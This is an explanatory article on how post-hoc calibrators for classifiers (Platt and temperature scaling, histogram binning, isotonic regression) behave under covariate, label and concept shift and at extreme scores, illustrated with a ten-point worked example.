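# How post-hoc calibration fails under distribution shift and on structurally unusual inputs

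## What does a post-hoc calibrator do?

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained classifier's scores so that people can use them as probabilities. A classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that sorts inputs into classes, such as junk and wanted email. Most classifiers also return a score, which should be higher when the class is more likely. Many keep the score between 0 and 1, like a probability, but nothing guarantees that 70% of the emails with a junk score of 0.7 are junk. A post-hoc calibrator is a second, much smaller function that takes the score and returns a corrected probability, without changing the classifier.

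Fitting the calibrator requires a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, describe the usual procedure as reserving part of the available data, training the classifier on the rest, and then using the reserved part to measure how far the scores differ from the observed outcomes and correct the scores.

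Calibration is useful when a decision depends on the probability itself, as when a charity chooses which past donors to write to. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, studied this decision with data from a 1998 data-mining contest. Asking a person for another gift costs 68 cents, so the charity should send a letter only if the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeds 68 cents. If the expected size is 10 dollars, the decision threshold, meaning the probability above which the charity should send the letter, is 0.068. If it is 20 dollars, the threshold is 0.034. Ranking donors from most to least likely to give would not show which of them are above their thresholds.

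### Scores, logits and calibration

Take the binary case first. Each input has a label $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The classifier is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s \quad \text{for every } s,$$

that is, if among inputs with score 0.7 a share of 0.7 turns out positive. This is a claim about groups, and no single outcome can refute it.

Many calibrators work on the logit of the score, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A score of 0.5 has logit 0, a score of 0.9 has logit 2.2 and a score of 0.99 has logit 4.6. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ leads back from logit to score. A neural network takes these steps in the other order, computing the logit first and the score from it. With $K$ classes it computes $K$ logits and turns them into probabilities with the softmax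 function:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}.$$

With many classes, people often care only whether the top class is right. The highest of the $K$ probabilities is then the classifier's confidence, and the "event" is that the predicted class $\hat Y$ matches the true one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, require that

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

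so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 about 80 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident where it states a probability of being right that is higher than the observed rate. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, point out that this top-class condition is much weaker than asking the whole vector of $K$ probabilities to match the class frequencies. It leaves open how the remaining probability falls on the other classes.

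Both definitions contain a probability $P$ over some population of inputs and labels, so a classifier can only be calibrated for a particular population.

### Measuring the gap

The running example has ten made-up points. Their scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95, and their labels, in the same order, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

Real-valued scores rarely repeat, so nobody can observe the rate of positives at a score of exactly 0.35. The usual solution is to sort the scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed rate of positives (or of correct predictions) against its average score. For a calibrated classifier the points lie near the diagonal, and for an overconfident one the high-confidence points fall below it. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table that Hallenbeck published in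 1920, with 123 rain forecasts in ten bins. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a chance of 40 to 49%. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so many authors draw a histogram beside it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and rate, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ points:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y(B_m) - \bar s(B_m)\bigr|.$$

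Here $\bar y$ is the observed rate in the bin and $\bar s$ is the average score. With five bins of width 0.2, the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds three of the ten points, with an average score of 0.533 and a rate of 0.333. It adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the total ECE of 0.222. With two bins of width 0.5, the same points give an ECE of 0.062, so an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the bins used.

The other two common measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between score and label, and log loss is the mean of the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

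$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (s_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{LogLoss} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl[y_i\ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\bigr].$$

(Brier's original definition sums the squared distances over all classes, which doubles the value in the binary case.) The raw scores of the ten points have a Brier score of 0.138 and a log loss of 0.425. Log loss has no upper limit and becomes infinite if even one input's actual outcome was given probability 0.

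The Brier score and log loss also reflect how well scores separate inputs with different labels, which ECE does not measure. Berta and colleagues imagine a city where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless, with an ECE of 0 and a poor Brier score of 0.25. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the expected Brier score or log loss is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss comes from the difference between a score and the observed rate at that score. Refinement loss remains because inputs with the same score have different labels. A calibrator can remove the calibration loss, but it cannot distinguish two inputs with the same score because it receives only the score.

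### Two smooth calibrators

Platt (1999) proposed the method now known as Platt scaling for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a distance from a boundary between the classes and makes no pretence of being a probability. He trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid curve to its outputs. In the form that Guo and colleagues use for neural networks, the calibrated probability is

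$$g(z) = \sigma(az+b),$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise log loss on the calibration set. The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the logits and $b$ shifts them all by the same amount.

The sigmoid has a justification. Suppose that the outputs for positives and for negatives follow two normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same variance $v$, and that a share $\pi$ of all inputs is positive. Bayes' rule then gives

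$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=0\mid z)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}\,z + \left(\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2v}\right),$$

which is $az+b$. So Platt scaling is exactly right when this picture of the scores is right, and Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, object that for many classifiers it is not. The share of positives, incidentally, is part of $b$.

The calibrator's effect also depends on whether its inputs are logits or probabilities. A slope between 0 and 1 applied to logits pulls every output towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence, but the same formula can hardly do that when applied to probabilities. When Silva Filho and colleagues applied it to the probabilities from an artificial overconfident classifier, most of the error remained.

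To guard against overfitting, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softened targets. *Probability Calibration Trees* gives these targets as $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ for positives and $1/(N_- + 2)$ for negatives, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative points. For the ten points, six positive and four negative, the targets would be 0.875 and 0.167.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into deep learning, keeps a single parameter, the temperature $T>0$, and divides all logits by it before the softmax:

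$$\hat q = \max_k\, \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards $1/K$ each, and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. For two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b=0$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether binary forecasts were calibrated.

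Fitting $T$ is a one-dimensional convex problem. On the ten points, log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 0.60. The raw scores were too close to 0.5 for these labels, so the calibrator moves a score of 0.70 up to 0.80 and a score of 0.35 down to 0.26. Mattei and Loureiro warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, log loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to 0, and the calibrator's outputs approach complete certainty. This can happen by luck with a small calibration set, and they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple guard.

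The method assumes that one stretch factor suits every class and confidence level. Silva Filho and colleagues applied it to an artificial three-class problem in which the classes needed different corrections. It improved the probabilities in one range and worsened them elsewhere.

### Two stepped calibrators

Histogram binning assumes no curve. Zadrozny and Elkan introduced it in their 2001 paper to repair naive Bayes classifiers, whose scores crowd near 0 and 1 because the method treats correlated features as independent evidence. The user cuts the score range into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and returns, for any score in a bin, the observed rate of positives there:

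$$g(s) = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i:\, s_i\in B_m} y_i \quad \text{for } s \in B_m.$$

Bins can have equal width, so that each spans the same range of scores, or equal mass, so that each holds the same number of calibration points. Zadrozny and Elkan used equal-mass bins, sorting the examples by score and dividing the list into equal parts. The method assumes that a single rate fits every score in a bin, which is more plausible when bins are narrow, and that each bin holds enough points to estimate that rate, which is more likely when bins are wide. Its output can take at most $M$ different values, and inputs with different scores get the same output if they fall in the same bin.

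Isotonic regression lets the data place the bin edges. Zadrozny and Elkan applied it to classifier scores in 2002. It takes the calibration points in order of score and finds the values $r_1,\dots,r_n$ that solve

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_n .$$

Isotonic regression's only assumption about the shape of the calibration function is that a higher score never means a lower probability. Implementations such as pycalib's *IsotonicRegression* rely on it too. The result is a step function. In both isotonic regression and histogram binning, a block is a range of scores that the calibrator maps to a single value, the mean label of the calibration points in that range.

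How much data isotonic regression needs depends on the method it is compared with. Kull and colleagues describe it as powerful but prone to overfitting on smaller datasets, where practitioners commonly use a logistic curve instead. Berta and colleagues compared it with a binning scheme whose values could both rise and fall. That scheme overfitted as its bins grew finer, while the requirement that values never decrease stopped isotonic regression from refining its bins enough to overfit. The two findings are compatible because this requirement constrains the fit more than free binning does, but less than a two-parameter curve does.

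### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on ten points

Ayer and colleagues published the standard method for solving the isotonic problem, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, in 1955. It starts with each point as its own block, whose value is the point's label. It merges neighbouring blocks whenever the left value is higher than the right, and gives the merged block the mean of its labels. If that mean is lower than the value of the block to its left, it merges those two as well. It stops when no block has a higher value than the block to its right.

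The starting values for the ten points are their labels: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The two points at 0.10 and 0.20 are in order. The first violation is the pair at 0.35 and 0.45, where a 1 comes before a 0. Merging them gives their mean, 0.5, which is above the 0 to the left, so no further merging is needed there. The next violation is the pair at 0.55 and 0.60, which also merges to 0.5. The block to its left has the same value, and equal values are allowed, so the two pairs form one block of four points. The last four labels are all 1 and need no change.

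The fitted map thus has three levels:

- 0 for the scores from 0.10 to 0.20 (two points);
- 0.5 for the scores from 0.35 to 0.60 (four points, two of them positive);
- 1 for the scores from 0.70 to 0.95 (four points).

The table sets this beside the other methods. The temperature column uses $T = 0.60$, and both versions of histogram binning have five bins.

| Score | Label | Temperature scaling | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins | Isotonic regression |
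|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.263 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.663 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.804 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.910 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.965 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Equal-width binning gives a score of 0.35 a higher calibrated probability than a score of 0.60, because the bin from 0.2 to 0.4 contains a single point, which is positive. Isotonic regression rules out such reversals. Equal-mass binning agrees with isotonic regression here only because of how these labels happen to fall. On the ten points, the isotonic fit lowers the Brier score from 0.138 to 0.100 and log loss from 0.425 to 0.277, and all the remaining loss comes from the middle block. These improvements are optimistic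 because they are measured on the same points used for the fit.

The algorithm determines the calibrated values only at the ten scores, not between them. A pure step function jumps somewhere between 0.20 and 0.35 and again between 0.60 and 0.70. Some software, as Silva Filho and colleagues describe, instead draws a straight line between neighbouring fitted points, so the output is flat within blocks and slopes between them. A new score of 0.30 would then receive 0.33, and a score of 0.65 would receive 0.75, neither of which is one of the three levels.

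### Same data, different data

On test data from the same source as the calibration set, these methods usually work well. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, calibrated it on 5,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. With 15 bins, the ECE was 16.5% before calibration. Isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%, histogram binning to 2.7% and temperature scaling to 1.3%. One exception was a set of Reuters news articles, on which a network's ECE was already low, at 0.85%, and all three calibrators raised it slightly.

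Guo and colleagues state that such results depend on the training, calibration and test data coming from the same distribution. Berta and colleagues note that every method that splits the data this way makes the same assumption. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues covers changes in class proportions and in the costs of errors, but explicitly excludes other shifts and unfamiliar inputs.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit the calibrator and the data it is applied to. Researchers commonly classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ changes.

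Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the probability of each label for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, suppose a bank builds its credit model on middle-aged customers and then opens a branch beside a university. Young applicants become far more common, but an applicant with a given age, income and history is as likely to repay as before.

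Label shift is a change in how common each label is, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza in January, but influenza still produces the same symptoms. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with a cough has influenza goes up.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, that isn't explained by a change in the class mix. For example, most office workers considered an invitation to an online meeting with strangers junk in 2019, but considered the same wording ordinary business a year later.

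Real shifts mix these, and the names describe idealised cases.

### Three things people call outliers

Distribution shift concerns a whole population of inputs, but a calibrator can also receive a single unusual input. The word "outlier" covers at least three different situations, which the ten points help to distinguish.

A score outlier is an input whose score lies outside the range of the calibration scores, or in a part of that range with almost no calibration scores. In the ten-point fit, the calibration scores run from 0.10 to 0.95, so an input with a score of 0.99 or 0.03 is a score outlier. Anyone can spot such an input from its score alone.

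A structural outlier is an input that differs in kind from the calibration data, regardless of its score, such as a new subtype of a disease, a record with a missing field, or a file in another format. This is a working definition, as the term seems to have no settled meaning in the calibration literature. Suppose the ten points were text emails and the next message is one large picture with no text. The classifier still returns an unremarkable score, say 0.60, and the isotonic calibrator maps it to 0.5, a rate it learned from ordinary text.

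An atypical point in the calibration set affects the map itself. The point at 0.35, for example, is a positive with a low score, which might be a rare case or a labelling mistake. If its label were 0, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm would find only one violation, at 0.55 and 0.60, and the lowest block would run from 0.10 to 0.45. Every later input with a score of 0.45 would then receive probability 0 instead of 0.5.

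## Why does a correct calibration map become wrong when the data change?

A calibrator fitted on finite data is an estimate, so its outputs differ somewhat from the true rates even without distribution shift. Statisticians have proved limits on this difference for some calibrators and shown that no such limit exists for others. One of the proofs contains a formula that separates the errors more data can fix from those it can't.

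### What holds when nothing changes

A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every possible distribution of inputs and labels. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are injective, meaning that they never give two different scores the same output. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) shows that no injective calibrator can have a distribution-free guarantee that, with some fixed probability above one half, the gap between a new input's output and the true rate at that output shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows.

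An injective calibrator gives each score a different output. The inputs with output 0.83 are therefore exactly those with one particular score, and the output is right only if 83% of inputs with that score have label 1. But continuous scores almost never repeat, so the calibration set has at most one label for any score. Suppose that in one case every label is a fair coin toss, whatever the score. In another, each score has a fixed label, but scores with label 0 and scores with label 1 alternate so finely and irregularly that any sample looks like coin tosses. No calibration set is enough to distinguish these cases, yet an output near 0.5 is right in the first and wrong by about 0.5 at every score in the second.

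The second world is hardly realistic, but the theorem implies that Platt scaling's success always depends on an assumption about how the rate varies with the score. It does not imply that Platt scaling does badly on ordinary data, though the assumption can fail even in simple cases. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example with only four equally common scores (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with infinite data. They also prove a finite-sample version of the impossibility result for ECE, showing that a procedure that guarantees a low ECE for every distribution must usually return a function that is piecewise constant over most inputs.

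Histogram binning avoids the problem by estimating only the average rate of 1s in each bin. In both imaginary worlds about half the labels in a wide bin are 1, so 0.5 is the correct output for the bin. Gupta and colleagues bound the error of all bins at once. With ten bins of 1,000 calibration points each, their formula puts every output within about 0.07 of its bin's true rate with 90% probability, even in the worst case of rates near one half. With 100 points per bin, the margin is 0.34. Their proof needs separate data for choosing the bin edges and for estimating the rates. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proves guarantees for the original method, which uses the same points for both.

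Isotonic regression is harder to analyse because the labels determine the blocks. If nearly every point could become its own block, the map would be almost injective and the impossibility result might apply. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, rule this out by counting. A block of $b$ binary labels can only have a mean of the form $a/b$. One point is enough for the values 0 and 1, but the value 1/2 needs at least two points, 1/3 and 2/3 need at least three, and so on. Since different blocks have different values, a map with many levels needs many large blocks and runs out of points. The largest possible number of levels is approximately

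$$\frac{3}{(4\pi^2)^{1/3}}\,n^{2/3} \approx 0.88\,n^{2/3}.$$

For 1,000 calibration points, this approximation gives a maximum of 88 levels, and the exact formula gives 89. For ten points, the maximum is five levels, and the running example has three. The same limit applies to histogram binning.

With so few levels, most calibration points share their block with many others, and averaging can do its work. Rossellini and colleagues conclude that the ECE of isotonic regression on new data from the same distribution is at most of order

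$$n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n},$$

whatever that distribution is, as long as the labels are binary. They know of no earlier nontrivial distribution-free bound on this quantity. It is a statement about the long run, though. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With the constants from the proof, the bound for 1,000 points at 90% probability is about 8.8, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, and it drops below 1 only after more than a billion points. The authors themselves think the bound is loose. They cite an earlier proof of the faster rate $n^{-1/3}$, which assumes that the true rate does not go up and down without limit as the score changes. For a weaker measure of error, which averages over ranges of outputs so that errors inside a range can cancel, the 2025 paper by Rossellini and colleagues gives isotonic regression a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

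*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, 2026) shows that a stepped map is perfectly calibrated on its calibration set exactly when each block's value is the mean of its labels. Isotonic regression and histogram binning use these means, so they are always perfectly calibrated on that set. The paper's guarantees for a new input require exchangeability, which means that the calibration points and the new point would be equally probable in any order. The guarantees are "distribution-free" because they allow any distribution, but it must be the same for the calibration points and the new point. A shift breaks this assumption because the new point is then recognisably different from the rest.

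### The error, block by block

The formula at the centre of the 2026 proof is short. Let a stepped calibrator have blocks $B_1,\dots,B_k$ with distinct outputs $a_1,\dots,a_k$. Let $P(B_j)$ be the share of inputs whose score falls in block $B_j$, and let $\mu_P(B_j)$ be the true rate of positives among them. Anyone who sees the output $a_j$ learns only that the score was somewhere in $B_j$, so the true rate at that output is the true rate of the block. Hence

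$$\mathrm{ECE}_P = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(B_j)\,\bigl|a_j - \mu_P(B_j)\bigr|.$$

Now let the inputs come from a new distribution $Q$. The blocks and outputs stay as they are, since nobody has refitted the calibrator, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{ECE}_Q = \sum_{j=1}^{k} Q(B_j)\,\bigl|a_j - \mu_Q(B_j)\bigr|.$$

Only two things can have changed: how often inputs fall in each block, and the rate of positives inside it.

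A change in the share of inputs that receive each output can change the ECE when some outputs are less accurate than others. Suppose that a calibrator returns 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, with errors of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.01, and that 45%, 10% and 45% of inputs receive these outputs. The ECE is 0.019. If the shares become 10%, 80% and 10%, it rises to 0.082, although each output is exactly as accurate as before. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) simulates a similar case with a raw classifier. An input is a number $x$ between −1 and 1, the true probability of a positive is $\sigma(x)$, and the classifier returns $\sigma(5x)$. Its error is 0 at $x=0$ and 0.30 at $x=0.5$. As the inputs move from one end of the range to the other, the rate of positives at each score stays fixed, but the ECE changes considerably.

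More calibration data reduces this kind of error. If few calibration points fell in a block, its output is poorly estimated, and that error affects more predictions if inputs in the block become common. With enough points in every block, all the outputs are accurate, and it no longer matters how the inputs are distributed across the blocks.

The rate inside a block is a different matter. By the triangle inequality,

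$$\bigl|a_j-\mu_Q(B_j)\bigr| \le \bigl|a_j-\mu_P(B_j)\bigr| + \bigl|\mu_P(B_j)-\mu_Q(B_j)\bigr|.$$

The first term on the right is the estimation error, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. The second measures the difference between the old and new populations and does not depend on the size of the calibration set. Ten million labels from the old population would give an extremely precise estimate of the old rate but would not reduce the second term.

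Part of the second term does depend on the calibrator, because the rate in a block can change just because scores move within it. In the simulation with $\sigma(5x)$, a histogram bin from 0.8 to 1 contains inputs whose true rate ranges from 0.57 at the lower end to 0.73 at the top, so the bin's rate could be almost anything in between, depending on where the inputs lie. Narrower bins would reduce this drift, and a larger calibration set makes them practical. Temperature scaling with $T=5$ would remove it altogether, since dividing the logit $5x$ by 5 gives the true probability for every input. Averaging over a block gives stepped calibrators their guarantee against strange rate curves, but it also exposes them to score shifts within the block that a smooth curve of the right shape would follow.

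If the outcome rate changes among inputs with exactly the same score, neither narrower blocks nor a better curve will help. Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift can all cause this change.

### Covariate shift: a new mix behind the same score

Take a block of high junk scores and suppose that it contains two kinds of email. Lottery offers (group A) are junk with probability 0.95. Shop newsletters (group B) are junk with probability 0.50, because half the people who receive them signed up for them. The classifier gives both the same scores. If the calibration set has 80 lottery offers for every 20 newsletters, the rate in the block is

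$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.86,$$

and a well-fitted calibrator returns 0.86. Then the shops begin their Christmas advertising and the mix becomes 20 to 80. The rate is now

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.59,$$

and the calibrator still returns 0.86. A lottery offer is as likely to be junk as before, and so is a newsletter. The output was never the probability for either group, only an average over a mix that no longer exists.

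The error equals the change in group A's share times the difference between the two groups' rates, here $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$. If the groups had the same rate, a change in the mix would cause no error. The error is largest when the mix shifts a lot between groups that the classifier scores alike but whose rates are very different.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) state in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the rate at a given score stays the same if and only if the average of the individual probabilities of the inputs with that score stays the same. The input distributions as a whole need not match. A classifier whose score equals each input's own probability always satisfies this condition, since all inputs with score 0.86 then have probability 0.86, and any mixture of them has the same average. Covariate shift can therefore change the rate at a score only when the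 classifier gives that score to inputs with different probabilities.

This also explains why the best calibrator can differ between two populations even though the classifier and the individual probabilities are the same. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses a synthetic binary problem to compare a calibrator fitted on the old data with one fitted on labels from the new data, and each is correct for the population it came from.

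Covariate shift can even reverse the order of two blocks. Suppose a lower block contains only one kind of email, with a rate of 0.70. After the Christmas advertising, its rate is still 0.70, but the rate in the higher block has fallen from 0.86 to 0.59, so a higher score now means a lower probability. Refitting isotonic regression on the new data will merge the two blocks, because it cannot represent this reversal.

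If we know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, we can reweight the old calibration points to match. Gupta and colleagues consider the problem hopeless if we have neither that knowledge nor any limit on how the inputs may change.

### Label shift: the same evidence, different odds

Covariate shift spares a perfect classifier, but label shift does not. The reason is visible in Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a positive divided by the probability of a negative. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, meaning the share of positives among all inputs. For an input whose score falls in block $B$,

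$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid B)}{P(Y=0\mid B)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(B\mid Y=1)}{P(B\mid Y=0)}.$$

The last factor measures how much more often positives than negatives receive such a score. Label shift leaves this factor unchanged, because the scores within each class keep their distribution. If the prevalence goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correct odds are therefore

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

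Suppose a hospital fits a calibrator on a study sample in which half the patients have a disease, then uses it on a ward where 10% do. An output of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds for this output fall to 4/9, which is a probability of 0.31 instead of the 0.80 the hospital expects.

The table gives the correct probabilities for several outputs if the prevalence falls to 10% or rises to 80%.

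| Output, fitted at 50% prevalence | Correct at 10% | Correct at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.997 |

On the logit scale, every output moves by the same amount, −2.2 when the prevalence goes from 50% to 10%. In Platt scaling, the intercept $b$ is therefore out of date, but the slope $a$ is still correct. A stepped calibrator has no intercept, so each level between 0 and 1 has to be changed separately. Levels of exactly 0 or 1 cannot move, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity by a constant leaves them unchanged.

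Pure label shift multiplies all odds by the same factor, so it never reverses the order of two blocks, as covariate shift can. The classifier ranks patients as well as before, so a team that monitors only the ranking will not notice a problem.

In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three classes whose shares change from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. They used the best possible classifier for the original data, so poor training could not explain the result. From its outputs they built prediction sets, which are sets of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. After the shift, the sets contained the true label less often than that. The same shift would lower the probability of the second class from 0.90 to 0.56 for an input that originally had probability 0.05 for each of the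 other two classes.

To use the odds formula, users have to estimate the new prevalence. The formula also assumes that the distribution of scores among sick patients, and among healthy ones, stays the same. If the study sample contained severe cases and the ward mostly sees mild ones, the scores of sick patients are distributed differently, so the last factor in Bayes' rule changes too.

### Concept shift: new labels for the same inputs

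Under concept shift the inputs' own probabilities change. In the email block, suppose that the mix stays at 80 to 20 but that a new law makes lottery companies write only to people who have asked them to. The probability that a lottery offer is junk falls from 0.95 to 0.70, and the rate in the block falls from 0.86 to

$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.66.$$

The emails may look the same as before. The classifier then gives them the same scores in the same proportions, and the calibrator returns the same outputs.

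Concept shift has no counterpart to the odds formula, which uses one number to correct every output under label shift. The label probabilities can change differently for each kind of input, and the old data don't limit by how much. Even a perfect classifier offers no protection, because the labels it predicted perfectly no longer apply. A change in labeling instructions is enough to cause concept shift. If a company tells its reviewers to count unwanted newsletters as junk only when they are also misleading, unwanted newsletters that aren't misleading lose their junk label, and the calibrator is out of date on the day the new instructions take effect.

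When the mix and the probabilities change together, their effects add up. If lottery offers fall from 80% to 20% of the block and their junk probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the block's junk rate drops by 0.32, to 0.54. The new mix accounts for 0.27 of that drop. The lower probability accounts for only 0.05, because few lottery offers are left in the block. Changes in the two groups' probabilities can also cancel. If the mix stays at 80 to 20 while the junk probability of lottery offers falls to 0.90 and that of newsletters rises to 0.70, the rate is 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86, exactly what the calibrator returns.

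### When shift does not cause overconfidence

In most of these examples the calibrator becomes overconfident, but that is due to the choice of examples. If the hospital had fitted its email filter during the Christmas advertising, with 20 lottery offers for every 80 newsletters, the calibrator would return 0.59. In January, when the mix returned to 80 lottery offers for every 20 newsletters, 86% of the emails in the block would be junk and the filter would be underconfident by 0.27. In general, a calibrator becomes overconfident when the new inputs in a block are harder for the classifier than the old ones, and underconfident when they are easier.

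Label shift usually causes overconfidence and underconfidence at once. In the hospital example, after the move to 10% prevalence, a patient with output 0.80 has a stated 80% chance of being sick, but the true chance is 31%. A patient with output 0.20 has a stated 80% chance of being healthy, but the true chance is 97%. The calibrator is badly overconfident about the patients it flags and underconfident about those it clears. ECE adds up absolute differences, so it measures the size of the errors but not their direction.

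A large shift can also leave a calibration map correct. Dong and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs follow a normal distribution whose centre moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The classifier's score is $1-0.25x^2$ and the true probability is $1-0.5|x|$, and both are the same for $x$ and $-x$. A score of 0.75, for instance, belongs to the inputs −1 and 1. The shift reduces the share of these inputs that are at −1 from about 73% to 27%, but both inputs have a true probability of 0.5, so the true probability at this score stays at 0.5. The same holds at every other score, where the true probability is also unchanged. The classifier is equally overconfident at 0.75 before and after the shift, and a calibrator that mapped 0.75 to 0.5 would remain correct.

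The example depends on a symmetry that real data will rarely have. The more common reason a shift does no harm is that the groups whose shares change have similar rates within each block, or that the classifier already separates the groups that differ. In practice, overconfidence is likely to be more common than underconfidence. Developers usually take the calibration set from the same collection as the training data, so a shift tends to bring in inputs that are less like the classifier's training data. This is only a tendency, and its strength has to be measured by experiment.

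## What do isotonic regression and histogram binning return at extreme scores?

A stepped calibrator returns its most confident values at the two ends of the score range, where it often has little data. In the ten-point example, isotonic regression returns exactly 1 for scores of 0.70 and above because the four labels there are all 1, and 0 for scores up to 0.20 because the two labels there are both 0. Histogram binning with five equal-width bins also returns 0 in the lowest bin and 1 in the highest. After a shift, some inputs may score closer to 0 or 1 than anything in the calibration set, and they usually get their probability from these same outermost blocks or bins.

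### Why the outer blocks return 0 and 1

Take the last calibration point in order of score, then the last two, the last three and so on, and compute the mean label of each group. The value of the top isotonic block is the highest of these means:

$$r_n = \max_{1\le k\le n}\ \frac1k\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} y_i .$$

The top block returns exactly 1 whenever the highest-scoring calibration point is positive, because the group containing only that point has a mean of 1 and no group can have a higher mean. Similarly, the bottom block returns exactly 0 whenever the lowest-scoring point is negative.

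When a classifier ranks inputs well, isotonic regression usually returns exactly 0 at the lowest scores and exactly 1 at the highest. Suppose that 90% of high-scoring inputs are positive, however high the score. The highest-scoring calibration point is then positive with probability 0.9, and if it is, the calibrator returns 1 where it should return 0.9. More calibration data doesn't make this error less likely, but it shrinks the range of scores affected. The block of points mapped to 1 ends at the first negative, which is on average the tenth point from the top. Ten points correspond to about a tenth of all inputs if the calibration set has 100 points, and to about one in 100,000 if it has a million.

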